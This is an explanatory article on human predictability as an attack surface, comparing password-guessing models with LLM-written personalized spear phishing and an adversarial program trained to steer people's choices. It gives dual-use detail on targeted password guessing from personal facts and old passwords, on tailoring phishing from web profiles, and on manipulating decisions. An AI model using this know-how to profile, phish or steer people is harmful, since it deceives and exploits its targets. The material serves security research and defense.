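# Human predictability as an attack surface for persuasive and manipulative AI

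## The comparison with passwords and the terms it needs

Human predictability is how well an outsider can work out in advance what a person will choose, believe or do. Computer security has long dealt with one form of it, the patterns in how people choose passwords. Software that learns these patterns from some people's passwords can guess the passwords of others. Artificial intelligence (AI) that reads and writes fluent text could extend the problem beyond passwords. Someone could use it to model a person's interests, contacts and habits of judgment, then use the model to deceive or steer that person.

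Two recent research systems mark the two ends of the comparison. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) took GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary web text, and trained it further on about 9.5 million passwords from RockYou, a leaked collection that reflects the habits of 2009. The resulting program generates likely passwords one character at a time. It has no information about any account's owner and works entirely from other people's choices. Older guessing methods work differently, but according to *KAPG* (2025) they also learn mainly from leaked passwords.

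The second system starts from a stranger's email address. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built software that searches the web for the address, summarizes what it finds in a short profile of the owner, and writes an email to suit that profile. They tested it on members of a university as part of the university's security training.

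In both password guessing and manipulation by AI, the attacker has never met the target and relies instead on regularities in what people do. To what extent does the predictability that makes passwords guessable also make people vulnerable to AI that models them?

### Language models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by estimating what comes next. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the idea with an unfinished sentence about the beautiful water of Walden Pond. Most readers would expect "blue", "green" or "clear" to follow, and nobody would expect "refrigerator". Minneker's (2026) course slides, also titled *N-gram Language Models*, give an example with numbers: after "The students opened their", the next word has a 35% chance of being "books", 22% "laptops", 15% "minds" and 0.01% "refrigerator". To write,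 the program picks a continuation according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The odds come from training. The model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text and adjusts its internal settings when the prediction is poor. Developers of chat assistants then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions. Further training on a special collection shifts the odds toward text like that in the collection, which is how GPT-2 became a password guesser. Anand and colleagues had the model predict one character at a time, so after "monke" it should rate "y" very likely.

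Changing the text before the blank also shifts the odds of what fills it, without any training. For example, "refrigerator" becomes a more plausible way to continue "The students opened their" if the sentence before it is about a cookery class. Similarly, placing a profile of a particular person before a request for an email produces an email fitted to that person. Researchers use the term "personalization" for fitting a message to its recipient.

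### Attack surfaces and social engineering

An attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can try to get a system, or a person, to do something harmful. According to the literature review *attack surface definitions*, Michael Howard conceived the term as a metaphor for judging risk while software is under development, and security professionals understand it in different ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it fairly strictly in its *attack surface* entry, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Under both definitions, a point belongs to the surface even if every attempt there fails. A person's attack surface, by extension, includes an inbox, a telephone and a chat window, along with the habits that make some approaches more likely to work than others.

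Social engineering means getting information, money or access by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. The longer definition in NIST's *social engineering* entry also includes the method, which is to associate with the person and win their trust.

Phishing is social engineering by digital message, most often email. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines it narrowly as luring someone to a counterfeit login service and capturing what they reveal there. NIST also lists broader definitions that cover any fraudulent request for sensitive data from a sender posing as a reputable person or business. In generic phishing the attacker sends the same message to many people, while in spear phishing the attacker writes each message for one recipient.

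An attacker can get into an account by guessing its password or by phishing its owner. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* notes that phishing works equally well on complex and simple passwords. This is because the owner hands the password over. Someone whose password has no predictable pattern can therefore still fall for a phishing email.

Spear phishing used to take a lot of human labor per victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off. An attacker could launch a crude attack on millions of people or a careful attack on one valuable target, but an attack was almost never both broad and careful. This protected ordinary people, who were not worth the effort. The paper argues that large language models (LLMs) could end the trade-off by taking over the reading and tailoring. The argument is mainly about cost. Cheaper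 tailoring makes more attempts worthwhile even if each message is no more convincing than a human's, so the argument leaves open how well tailoring works on recipients.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Much influence is not an attack. Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, for example by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasons that people can consciously evaluate from influence that often works covertly. Coercion uses force to restrict what a person can choose.

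Papers use different terms for nearly the same distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and uses "rational persuasion" for the kind that works through open goals, facts and sound reasons.

Philosophers disagree about exactly where the line falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts by whether they see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. If manipulation must be hidden, a teenager who nags for a phone does not manipulate, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. If every non-rational influence counts, so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for an interview. Trickery describes what Iago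 does to Othello but fits peer pressure badly, and an account built on pressure alone leaves out simple misdirection. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation is either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. The working definition above is close to his. It covers most clear cases but does not explain what they have in common.

A surgeon's choice of words is a good borderline case of manipulation. The surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both convey the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation after hearing the first. A surgeon who picks the first for that reason could argue that the figure has to be given in some form, and that even giving both means putting one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some bumping is unavoidable on a crowded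 subway car, but this does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The patient can easily work out the fatality rate from the survival rate, but it is much harder to examine how the wording influences the decision. There is no consensus on whether such framing is manipulative.

Experiments have the same problem, because a change of mind looks the same on a questionnaire however it came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behavior "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and they separately count how often the AI uses manipulative tactics.

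### Entropy

In security, entropy measures an attacker's uncertainty about a secret, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A four-digit PIN drawn at random could be any of 10,000, so a guesser needs about 5,000 tries on average. If people choose their own PINs and half of them pick one of a hundred favorites, such as birth years and repeated digits, an attacker who tries only those hundred will get into half the accounts. All 10,000 PINs are still available, but the choices have low entropy, meaning they cluster on a few likely options.

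Rules that add possibilities may therefore add little uncertainty. In an example from NIST, a user who would have chosen "password" will quite probably choose "Password1" when a site requires a capital and a digit, and "Password1!" when it also requires a symbol. The same appendix warns that entropy, which is easy to calculate for a secret produced by a known random process, is hard to estimate for one chosen by a person.

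Uncertainty also depends on who is guessing. A password built from a daughter's birthday is hard for a stranger to guess but much easier for someone who has seen the family's photographs. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) separates trawling, in which the attacker knows nothing about the individual, from targeted guessing, in which the attacker uses personal facts or the same person's other passwords.

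### How researchers measure influence

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, treat the groups differently and compare the results. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, gullibility and every other trait, so a later difference too large to be luck is an effect of the treatment. A survey that compares people who already use chatbots with people who avoid them can't show that chatbots caused a difference, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

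The study by Akbulut and colleagues shows how this works for beliefs. Participants rate their belief on a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discuss it for at least five exchanges with an AI that argues for one side, while a control group reads fixed information cards that are also one-sided. Everyone rates their belief again afterward, and the change between the two ratings is the belief shift. The comparison measures how much more a conversation shifts beliefs than one-sided reading does. If ratings moved 12 points after conversations and 7 points after cards (invented figures), the effect of the conversation would be the 5-point difference.

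When the outcome is a share of people, the difference between two groups is measured in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 3% is an increase of one percentage point, or 50%. The 50% figure sounds far more alarming, but only the percentage-point figure shows how many more people an attack reaches.

Studies use different scales, so their results are easier to compare in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. On a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If ratings on such a curve have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 5 points is a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60% of it.

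Correlation describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Researchers use it to compare a model's predictions with people's real answers. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with those answers account for only a quarter of the variation in them. A high correlation can also hide a constant error, since predictions that are all ten points too high still rise and fall with the real answers.

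Phishing studies usually report a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a message. The rate depends on whether it includes blocked messages. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails, spam filters stop 200, and 40 people click, the rate is 4% of messages sent but 5% of messages delivered. Czybik and colleagues measure clicks as initial engagement, after which a real attacker would go on to steal a password or install harmful software.

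### The chain from data to response

An attack that exploits predictability is a chain of five links: data about people, a model of their choices, a prediction for one person, an action chosen from that prediction, and the person's response.

| Link | Guessing a password | Writing a spear phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Data about people | Other users' leaked passwords | General text, and public web pages about the recipient |
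| Model of their choices | Which characters tend to follow which | A language model combined with a short profile |
| Prediction for one person | Passwords the owner may have chosen | What the recipient would find credible |
| Action | Trying those passwords | Sending the email |
| Response | None needed beyond the original choice of password | Clicking, ignoring or reporting |

A break at any link stops the attack. If someone has no public traces, the profile is empty. The model can't predict a randomly chosen password, however many leaked passwords it was built from, and a limit on login attempts can block the action even when the prediction is good. The attacker can still start again with other data or another approach.

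The links are not always separate pieces of software. Czybik and colleagues' system goes from profile to email with no step that forecasts whether the recipient will click. The prediction is implicit in the choice of a sender and a topic, and only the click tests it. Other researchers test the prediction alone, by having a model answer survey questions as a given person would. Success in such a test is evidence about the third link but not about the fifth.

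The comparison with passwords is also weakest at the fifth link. A correct guess works whatever the password's owner now thinks of it, because they made the relevant choice when they set it. Someone who receives an email still has to decide how to respond, and may telephone the supposed sender.

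## How password models learn what people choose

To guess passwords in the fewest tries, an ideal attacker would learn exactly how popular every password on a site is and try them in order from most to least popular. Let p₁ be the share of users who have the most popular password, p₂ the share who have the next most popular, and so on. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) measures passwords against this ideal attacker because results from real guessing software depend heavily on who runs it. For example, two teams attacked the same set of MySpace passwords three years apart, and the later team was about a hundred times more efficient because it had a better word list.

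### Measures of guessability

Entropy in the usual sense is Shannon entropy, to which each password contributes its share multiplied by the logarithm of one over that share:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a user's password if each question can be about any group of passwords, such as "Is it one of these million?" A login page only reveals whether one particular password is right, so entropy can be a very poor estimate of how long guessing takes.

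Suppose half of a site's users choose the same password and the other half use random 128-bit strings. An attacker can open half of the accounts with one guess, even though the Shannon entropy of the passwords is 65 bits, the same as that of a random secret that takes about 18 quintillion guesses on average. The shared password contributes 0.5 × 1 bit to that total. Each random string has a share of 1 in 2¹²⁹, so together the strings contribute 0.5 × 129 bits.

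Three other measures describe guessing more directly:

- Min-entropy is −log₂ p₁. It depends only on the most popular password and is 1 bit in the example.
- The success rate after b guesses is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_b, the sum of the b largest shares. In the example it is 50% after one guess and hardly any higher after a billion.
- The work needed to break a given share of accounts is the smallest number of guesses whose shares add up to it. In the example, half of the accounts take one guess each, and three quarters take about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

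The example site is therefore very weak against an attacker who wants only half of the accounts and unbreakable for one who wants three quarters, so no single number can describe its security. The average number of guesses per account fails as a measure for the same reason entropy does. In the RockYou leak, just over twenty of the 32 million users appear to have random 128-bit passwords, which is enough to push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses.

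Bonneau also converts success rates back into bits by finding the size of a random secret that would be equally hard to guess. In the earlier example of four-digit PINs, an attacker who makes 100 guesses per account opens half of the accounts, the same share as if everyone chose at random from 200 PINs. The PINs therefore provide about 7.6 bits of security against this attacker, compared with 13.3 bits for PINs drawn at random from all 10,000.

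These measures describe a whole population. For a single password, researchers use the guess number, which is how many guesses a model makes, starting with the most likely, before it reaches that password.

### What 70 million Yahoo users chose

Bonneau needed a very large sample of real passwords but did not want to see any of them. With Yahoo's cooperation, he had a server scramble each password with a secret key as people logged in, count how often each scrambled value occurred, and then destroy the key. The counts show how many users had the most common password, but not what it was. Over 48 hours in May 2011, the server counted the passwords of 69,301,337 users.

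The most popular password belonged to 1.08% of them. Converted from bits into guesses, Bonneau's other estimates give the following picture.

| Guesses per account | Share of accounts opened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08% |
| 10 | about 1.8% |
| 1,000 | about 7% |
| 55,000 | 25% |
| 2.1 million | 50% |
| 106 million | 75% |

Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide about 10 bits of security against someone who can make only a few guesses at a login page, and about 20 bits against someone with unlimited guesses who wants to break into half of the accounts. The last three rows of the table are less certain than the others because about 42% of users had a password that was unique in the sample. Bonneau therefore had to estimate how common rare passwords are by fitting a statistical curve, and his test showed that the curve doesn't match the data exactly.

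Bonneau also compared hundreds of groups of users, and none chose well. People over 55 did slightly better than people under 25. Users who had stored a payment card avoided the weakest passwords, but their passwords were no harder than average to guess for an attacker with many tries. A sign-up form with a strength indicator and a six-character minimum made almost no difference against an attacker with only a few guesses, and added only about one bit of strength against an attacker with many. If people chose weak passwords only because they didn't care about the account, a payment card should have made more difference. Bonneau suggests that users may be unwilling or unable to do better, although Yahoo imposed few rules at the time and stricter ones might have changed the results.

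The groups also chose many of the same passwords. With 1,000 guesses per account, an attacker would open 5% of Portuguese speakers' accounts using the worldwide list and about 11% using a list made for Portuguese speakers. No other language group gave a larger gain. Knowing what kind of person owns an account therefore only about doubles the attacker's success rate.

In *Guessing human-chosen secrets*, Bonneau (2012) applied the measures used for passwords to bank PINs, personal names and answers to security questions, and concluded that secrets chosen by people have universal limits.

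### From a list to a model

To guess passwords that aren't on a leaked list, an attacker needs a way to generate new candidates that resemble the leaked ones. Early cracking tools used handwritten rules that turned "john" into "John", "J0HN" and "nhoj". Later methods learn the patterns from leaks and give each possible password a probability, so the attacker can try the most likely ones first.

Most of them start from the chain rule of probability. It breaks the probability of a whole password into a series of easier questions about what comes next. With invented figures, the calculation for "cat1" is:

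P(cat1) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(t | ca) × P(1 | cat) × P(end | cat1)

= 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00009

The vertical bar means "given". Here, 5% of passwords start with "c", 30% of those continue with "a", and so on until the password ends. About 9 users in 100,000 would have this password. The chain rule is exact, but using it requires good estimates of what comes next after every possible beginning, and even a huge leak contains few examples of most long beginnings.

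A Markov model solves this by predicting each character from only the last few. A model that uses the last two replaces P(1 | cat) with P(1 | at), which it estimates by counting how often "at" occurs in the leak and how often a "1" follows it. It can therefore produce passwords that the leak doesn't contain, such as "bat1" from a leak containing only "cat1" and "bath". However, its predictions ignore how the password began. Using more characters helps, but longer sequences again have too few examples. The Markov model inside *KAPG* uses the last four characters and falls back to three, two or one when the longer sequence isn't in its training data.

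Probabilistic grammars divide a password into blocks instead of single characters. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2009), in *Password Cracking Using Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, had software learn from leaked passwords how often people use each pattern of letters, digits and symbols, and how often each block fills its place in the pattern. For "cat1", again with invented figures:

P(cat1) = P(three letters, then one digit) × P(cat | three letters) × P(1 | one digit)

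= 0.01 × 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.00001

This is a ninth of the Markov model's estimate. The better model is the one that guesses more real passwords sooner, so neither figure is correct in itself. A grammar can combine any word and any number from the leak, even if no leaked password paired them. *When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grammar cracked between 28% and 129% more passwords than John the Ripper, a popular tool built on handwritten rules.

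Neural networks return to predicting one character at a time, but they replace the table of counts with a large set of adjustable numbers. They can use the whole beginning of a password and treat similar beginnings alike, so they can make predictions from beginnings they haven't seen before. Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, used such a network to estimate how well passwords resist guessing. The group reported in *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)* (2017) that it outperformed other popular guessing methods and could also be made small enough to run inside a web page, where it warns people as they choose a password. Its disadvantage is speed. In a comparison in *KAPG*, the network took more than a day to train and produced about 3,600 guesses per second, while a fast Markov program trained in five seconds and produced 1.7 million.

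Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, can refer directly to every earlier character when they predict the next. *PassGPT* (Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj, 2023) trained one from scratch on leaked passwords. The model guessed twice as many unseen passwords as the best systems based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network invents passwords and another tries to tell them from real ones.

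More sophisticated models help mainly when an attacker has many guesses. The most common patterns are so regular that a person can write them down as rules. In tests by Anand and colleagues, the rule-based program Hashcat found slightly more passwords within 100,000 guesses than their own transformer, PassGPT+, but the transformer was ahead from a million guesses onward.

### Guessing one person's password

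All of these models also work for targeted guessing, where they estimate how likely a password is given the owner's name, birthday or old passwords. Carlini and colleagues point out that language models could collect such facts from social media and produce guesses that fit them.

In *Targeted online password guessing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built TarGuess, a set of models for attackers with different kinds of information about their target. They tested the models on ten large collections of real passwords, allowing 100 guesses per account. Given a person's password from another site and some personal facts, the best models guessed the passwords of over 73% of ordinary users and over 32% of users who knew about security.

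Personal facts help an attacker guess a password even without an old one to work from. The language model that Zou and colleagues trained on password data guessed between 12.5% and 31.6% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 guesses when given only personal facts. The Yahoo figures imply that 100 guesses based on popularity would open between 2% and 7% of accounts. The comparison is rough because the users and sites differ, but it suggests that knowing someone's name and birthday helps an attacker more than knowing their language or age group.

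An old password helps an attacker even more, because people reuse passwords. Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, cite research finding that the average user has 80 to 107 online accounts, that between 20% and 59% of users reuse a password exactly, and that another 21% to 33% change an existing one slightly. If the password was reused exactly, the attacker can guess it on the first try without a model.

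Li and Wang study the harder case, in which the person's two passwords differ. Their model applies the chain rule to the new password, conditioning every step on the old one. It also stores examples of how other people changed their passwords and looks up the most similar ones as it generates each character. This helps with changes that leave few characters in common, such as replacing "shark" with "bear" but keeping part of the number that followed it. Within 100 guesses, the model found the new password for 25.4% of ordinary users and 10.3% of security-savvy ones. *Pass2Edit* (2023), an earlier model for the same task, reached 24.2% and 11.7% in its own tests.

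The models in these experiments guess a target's password by starting from the target's old password and applying patterns learned from how other people change theirs. Li and Wang drew on collections with 4.8 billion passwords in total.

### Whether general knowledge can replace password data

Language models are trained on far more text about people than password models are, but three small ones guessed passwords poorly when Rehman and colleagues tested them without any training on leaks. The researchers gave each model 20,000 profiles that included names, birth dates, hobbies and favorite words, and asked for ten likely passwords per person. The best model was right for 1.34% of the profiles, even though the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation when checking its answers. The older methods they compared succeeded for 17% to 31%.

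This is weaker evidence than it appears. Software, not real people, created the profiles and passwords, and the older methods may have done well because their rules resembled the ones the software used. The paper also reports inconsistent figures, such as a score for one rule-based method that is 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the discussion. The largest language model tested had 1.1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, far fewer than today's leading models have. The experiment shows that small models can write things that look like passwords without guessing the right ones, but it doesn't show how well a much stronger model would guess real people's passwords.

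Zou and colleagues provide better support for the same conclusion. They took general language models, which they describe as limited at guessing passwords accurately despite their skill with text, and trained them further on real password data. These models beat the leading specialized methods in all four situations studied, which included guessing with and without personal facts.

General knowledge does seem to help once a model has password data. *KAPG* (2025) adds outside vocabulary, such as fashionable words, names, and film and game titles, to an ordinary Markov model. In the paper's example, a model trained on older leaks gives "i" a 5% chance of coming next in a password that begins "cov". Mixing in the outside vocabulary, which contains "covid19", raises that chance to 35%. About 41% of the passwords in each of two leaks, from RockYou in 2009 and the study site Mathway in 2020, contained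 a word from the researchers' lists.

The system found an average of 36.5% more passwords than three grammar and Markov models when the training and test passwords came from the same site, and 74.7% more when they came from different sites. Outside knowledge helped most when password data was scarce. For passwords from a different site, the system's average lead over the standard grammar was 284% with 180,000 training passwords but 101% with 1.8 million. The system only matched the neural network from Melicher and colleagues. The comparisons also allow 10²⁵ guesses, which would take about 300,000 years at a trillion guesses per second, so they are a much better measure of which passwords a model can eventually reach than of what an attacker could achieve.

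Anand and colleagues added general knowledge differently, by starting from GPT-2, which had already been trained on web text. With 100 million guesses, their model, PassGPT+, found 22.5% of the test passwords, compared with 19.4% for PassGPT, which learned from passwords alone. Without further training, it also found 17.7% of a set of passwords from a 2020 leak, so habits from 2009 were evidently still useful eleven years later. Both tests excluded every password that was in the training data, so these figures leave out the easiest successes and aren't shares of accounts.

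It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having learned English, because PassGPT+ also has twelve layers instead of eight and was trained on its data three times instead of once. Anand and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. They ran each test only once, though they consider the gap at 100 million guesses too large to be chance.

These experiments suggest that models learn what people choose from data on the same kind of choice, and that fluency alone is not enough. Ordinary text contains the names, dates and words that people put into passwords, but much less about which ones they pick, how they shorten them and what they add at the end. A guess that gets any of this wrong fails. A model that has learned these habits from leaked passwords can then make good use of knowledge about the world. Stronger general models may narrow the gap with models trained on passwords,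 especially if their training text included leaked lists, but then they too would be using password data.

### The conditions that make guessing work

Password guessing succeeds because of four conditions as well as good models. Researchers and attackers have huge samples of real passwords. A password stays the same until its owner changes it, and guessing doesn't affect it. Each guess is clearly right or wrong. Finally, a guess takes little time and computation, so a model can be wrong millions of times and still find the password.

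All four hold when an attacker steals a site's password file. Sites normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. The attacker hashes guesses on their own computer, where the site can't interfere, and looks for a match. Online guessing happens at the login page, where the site can limit failed attempts and lock the account.

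| Condition | Stolen password file | Login page with lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Huge samples of real choices | Holds | Holds, since the samples come from earlier leaks |
| Fixed answer | Holds | Mostly holds, but a warning may lead the owner to change the password |
| Clear signal of success | Holds | Holds until the account locks |
| Cheap repeated tries | Holds, though slower hashes raise the cost | Weakens greatly |

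Limits on password guesses vary. Bonneau mentions a US government guideline of 3, a recommendation of 10 from usability research, and many sites with no limit. At Yahoo, 10 guesses would have opened about 1.8% of accounts, and 2.1 million would have opened half.

A lockout protects a particular person better than a population. The limit applies to each account, so an attacker who will take any account can make ten guesses at each of a million accounts and, at the Yahoo rates, would get into about 18,000 of them. An attacker who wants one particular account gets only ten guesses, and none is likely to work if the owner uses a random password from a password manager.

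Tight limits on login attempts also make the first few guesses matter more, and personal facts help most with those guesses. Lancaster University (2016), where one of the TarGuess researchers worked, noted that US guidelines at the time told sites to allow no more than 100 attempts in 30 days. TarGuess could get into most ordinary users' accounts within 100 guesses when it had an old password and some personal facts.

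## From predicting a choice to changing one

An attacker who guesses a password correctly can get into the account, because the site admits anyone who enters it. Few other predictions about people are enough on their own to benefit an attacker. An attacker may confidently predict that a stranger will ignore a request for money, but profits only by finding a request the stranger will grant. To find one, the attacker needs to know how the stranger's behavior would change in response to what the attacker does.

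### When prediction alone is enough

In the game of matching pennies, a player who can predict the opponent needs nothing else. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both reveal their coins at the same moment. The matcher wins the other player's coin if the two sides match and loses a coin if they differ. Suppose the matcher predicts the other player's choice correctly with probability q and always plays the predicted side. The matcher's average winnings per round are:

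q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

A matcher who guesses correctly half the time breaks even. One who is right 60% of the time earns 0.2 coins per round, and a perfect predictor earns a whole coin. The other player's only protection is to be unpredictable. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that randomizing one's own moves can be easy, but there is no limit to how hard it can be to spot a pattern in someone else's.

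People who choose for themselves instead of tossing the coin leave patterns even when they try not to. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes a physics experiment for which about 100,000 people typed more than 97 million zeros and ones into an online game. The physicists needed unpredictable choices to set their instruments, so the game included a program that tried to predict each digit, and players scored better when it failed. Players still typed a zero 52% of the time and switched digits about 64% of the time. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win about 0.28 coins per round from them, without knowing anything about the individual player.

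In matching pennies, the predictor wins by being right. Password guessing works the same way, and so does burglary, where a thief profits from predicting when a house will be empty. In phishing, scams and political persuasion, a correct prediction is not enough, because the attacker needs the target to take a particular action.

### Predictable but not exploitable

A person who never reads out a login code, the short number a bank sends to confirm that a customer is really logging in, is perfectly predictable to a scammer who phones and asks for it. In matching pennies, perfect prediction would win every round. Here it does not harm her, because the scammer gains only if she reads out the code. She is safe only from this direct request, however. The prediction might save the scammer a call, or suggest another approach, such as a counterfeit login page where she types the code herself.

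An attacker can also succeed without being able to predict individual choices. Suppose someone opens the links in half of the emails he receives, choosing at random. Nobody can predict whether he will open a particular one, and this would protect him in a game of matching pennies. But an attacker who sends him ten emails still has a 99.9% chance that he opens at least one link.

A person is predictable if an outsider can work out what they will choose, and exploitable if the outsider can lead them to a choice that benefits the outsider at their expense. Statisticians describe the difference using two possible outcomes for each person: what they would do if left alone, Y(0), and what they would do after receiving a message, Y(1). A forecast of ordinary behavior estimates Y(0). The effect of the message is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person on the same occasion.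 Records of how people behave without the message contain only Y(0), however many people they cover. The most reliable way to learn the effect is a randomized experiment.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) shows that predicting what people will do can be a poor guide to whose choices a message will change. In an experiment with over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York, some received emails and text messages reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then used the results to estimate the effect of reminding only some of the students. Starting with those who seemed least likely to apply, which requires only a forecast, did very poorly. The best policy started with students whose chance of applying was in the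 middle, and reminding half of the students in this way would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone in 2017.

Forecasts were still useful once the researchers combined them with experimental data. Direct estimates of each student's response to the reminders were noisy. A simpler model did better by assuming that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If a reminder doubled the odds (an invented figure), the effects would be:

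| Chance of applying without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

Under this assumption, the students whose behavior is hardest to predict are the easiest to influence, and a reminder has no effect on someone who is certain to refuse. Athey and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ in other settings. A reminder mostly helps people do something they already half intend to do, whereas a scam may work by making a harmful choice look like a different one. The experiment still shows that an attacker who targets the people a forecast singles out may be choosing the wrong people.

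### The personalization gain

The colleges' problem was whom to contact. If messages cost almost nothing, an attacker can contact everyone, and the problem becomes what to write to each person. Let t(m, x) be the effect of message m on person x, such as the increase in the chance that they click on a link. The personalization gain is the extra effect of giving each person their best message instead of giving everyone the best single message:

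gain = average over x of [largest t(m, x) for any m] − largest average of t(m, x) for any single m

The gain can't be negative, because an attacker who can choose a message for each person can always send everyone the same one. Comparing with the *best* single message matters because a tailored email may beat a clumsy generic one simply by being better written, and that advantage would remain if everyone received the same well-written email.

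Suppose there are two messages, A and B, and two groups of equal size. The table gives invented effects for two cases.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: message A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Case 1: message B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Case 1: best message for each group | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Case 2: message A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Case 2: message B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Case 2: best message for each group | 10 | 8 | 9 |

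In case 1 the groups respond differently, but A is the better message for both, so the gain from perfect targeting is 0. In case 2 the best message depends on the group. Sending A to everyone has an average effect of 6 and perfect targeting has an effect of 9, so the gain is 3.

An attacker gets the full gain from targeting only if the model never confuses the groups. Suppose the model identifies a person's group correctly with probability a, whichever group they belong to. In case 2, the average effect is then 10a + 2(1 − a) on group 1 and 8a + 2(1 − a) on group 2, which averages to 2 + 7a across both groups. At 70% accuracy, the average effect is 6.9, less than a third of the way from the best single message to perfect targeting. At an accuracy of 4/7, or about 57%, targeting only equals the single message, and below that it does worse. A model can therefore tell people apart better than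 chance and still make an attack less effective, unless the attacker realizes how inaccurate it is and ignores it.

In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) trace the gain from personalization to such crossovers, where the message that works best overall is not the best for some people. They illustrate this with two invented marketing experiments. Customers' responses vary with income in the same way in both. In one, the two messages bring in averages of 24.5 and 26.5, and choosing each customer's message by income brings in 0.4 more than sending everyone the better one. In the other, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and choosing by income adds nothing because the second message is better for everyone.

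The gain from personalizing messages depends on the gap between their average effects, how much people vary in their response to the same message, and how similarly each person responds to different messages. If the people who fall for one scam also tend to fall for every other, a model that identifies them can help an attacker choose whom to contact but not what to write. Shchetkina and Berman estimate personalization gains of 4% and 18% over the best single message in two large experiments that encouraged flu vaccination. In both, they calculate that using messages with less similar effects on the same person would have offered the most room to increase the gain.

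### Training software to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, went from predicting people's choices to changing them. They first recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices toward a goal. They trained it on the network because it needed a very large number of attempts, which would have been too slow with people. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

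The imitation network came from an earlier paper, *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), in which 101 people chose between two buttons that sometimes earned them a snack. Two thirds of them had depression or bipolar disorder. The network predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than standard models of learning did. One reason is that healthy participants and those with depression were more likely to switch buttons after a reward, whereas in standard models a reward makes people more likely to repeat a choice.

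**Choosing between two squares.** The first of the three tasks came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A player chooses between two squares 100 times and sees after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares carry a reward, aiming to make the player favor one square, the target. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't just put more rewards on the target.

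Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation network on the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary did this by placing rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. For example, some simulated players tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

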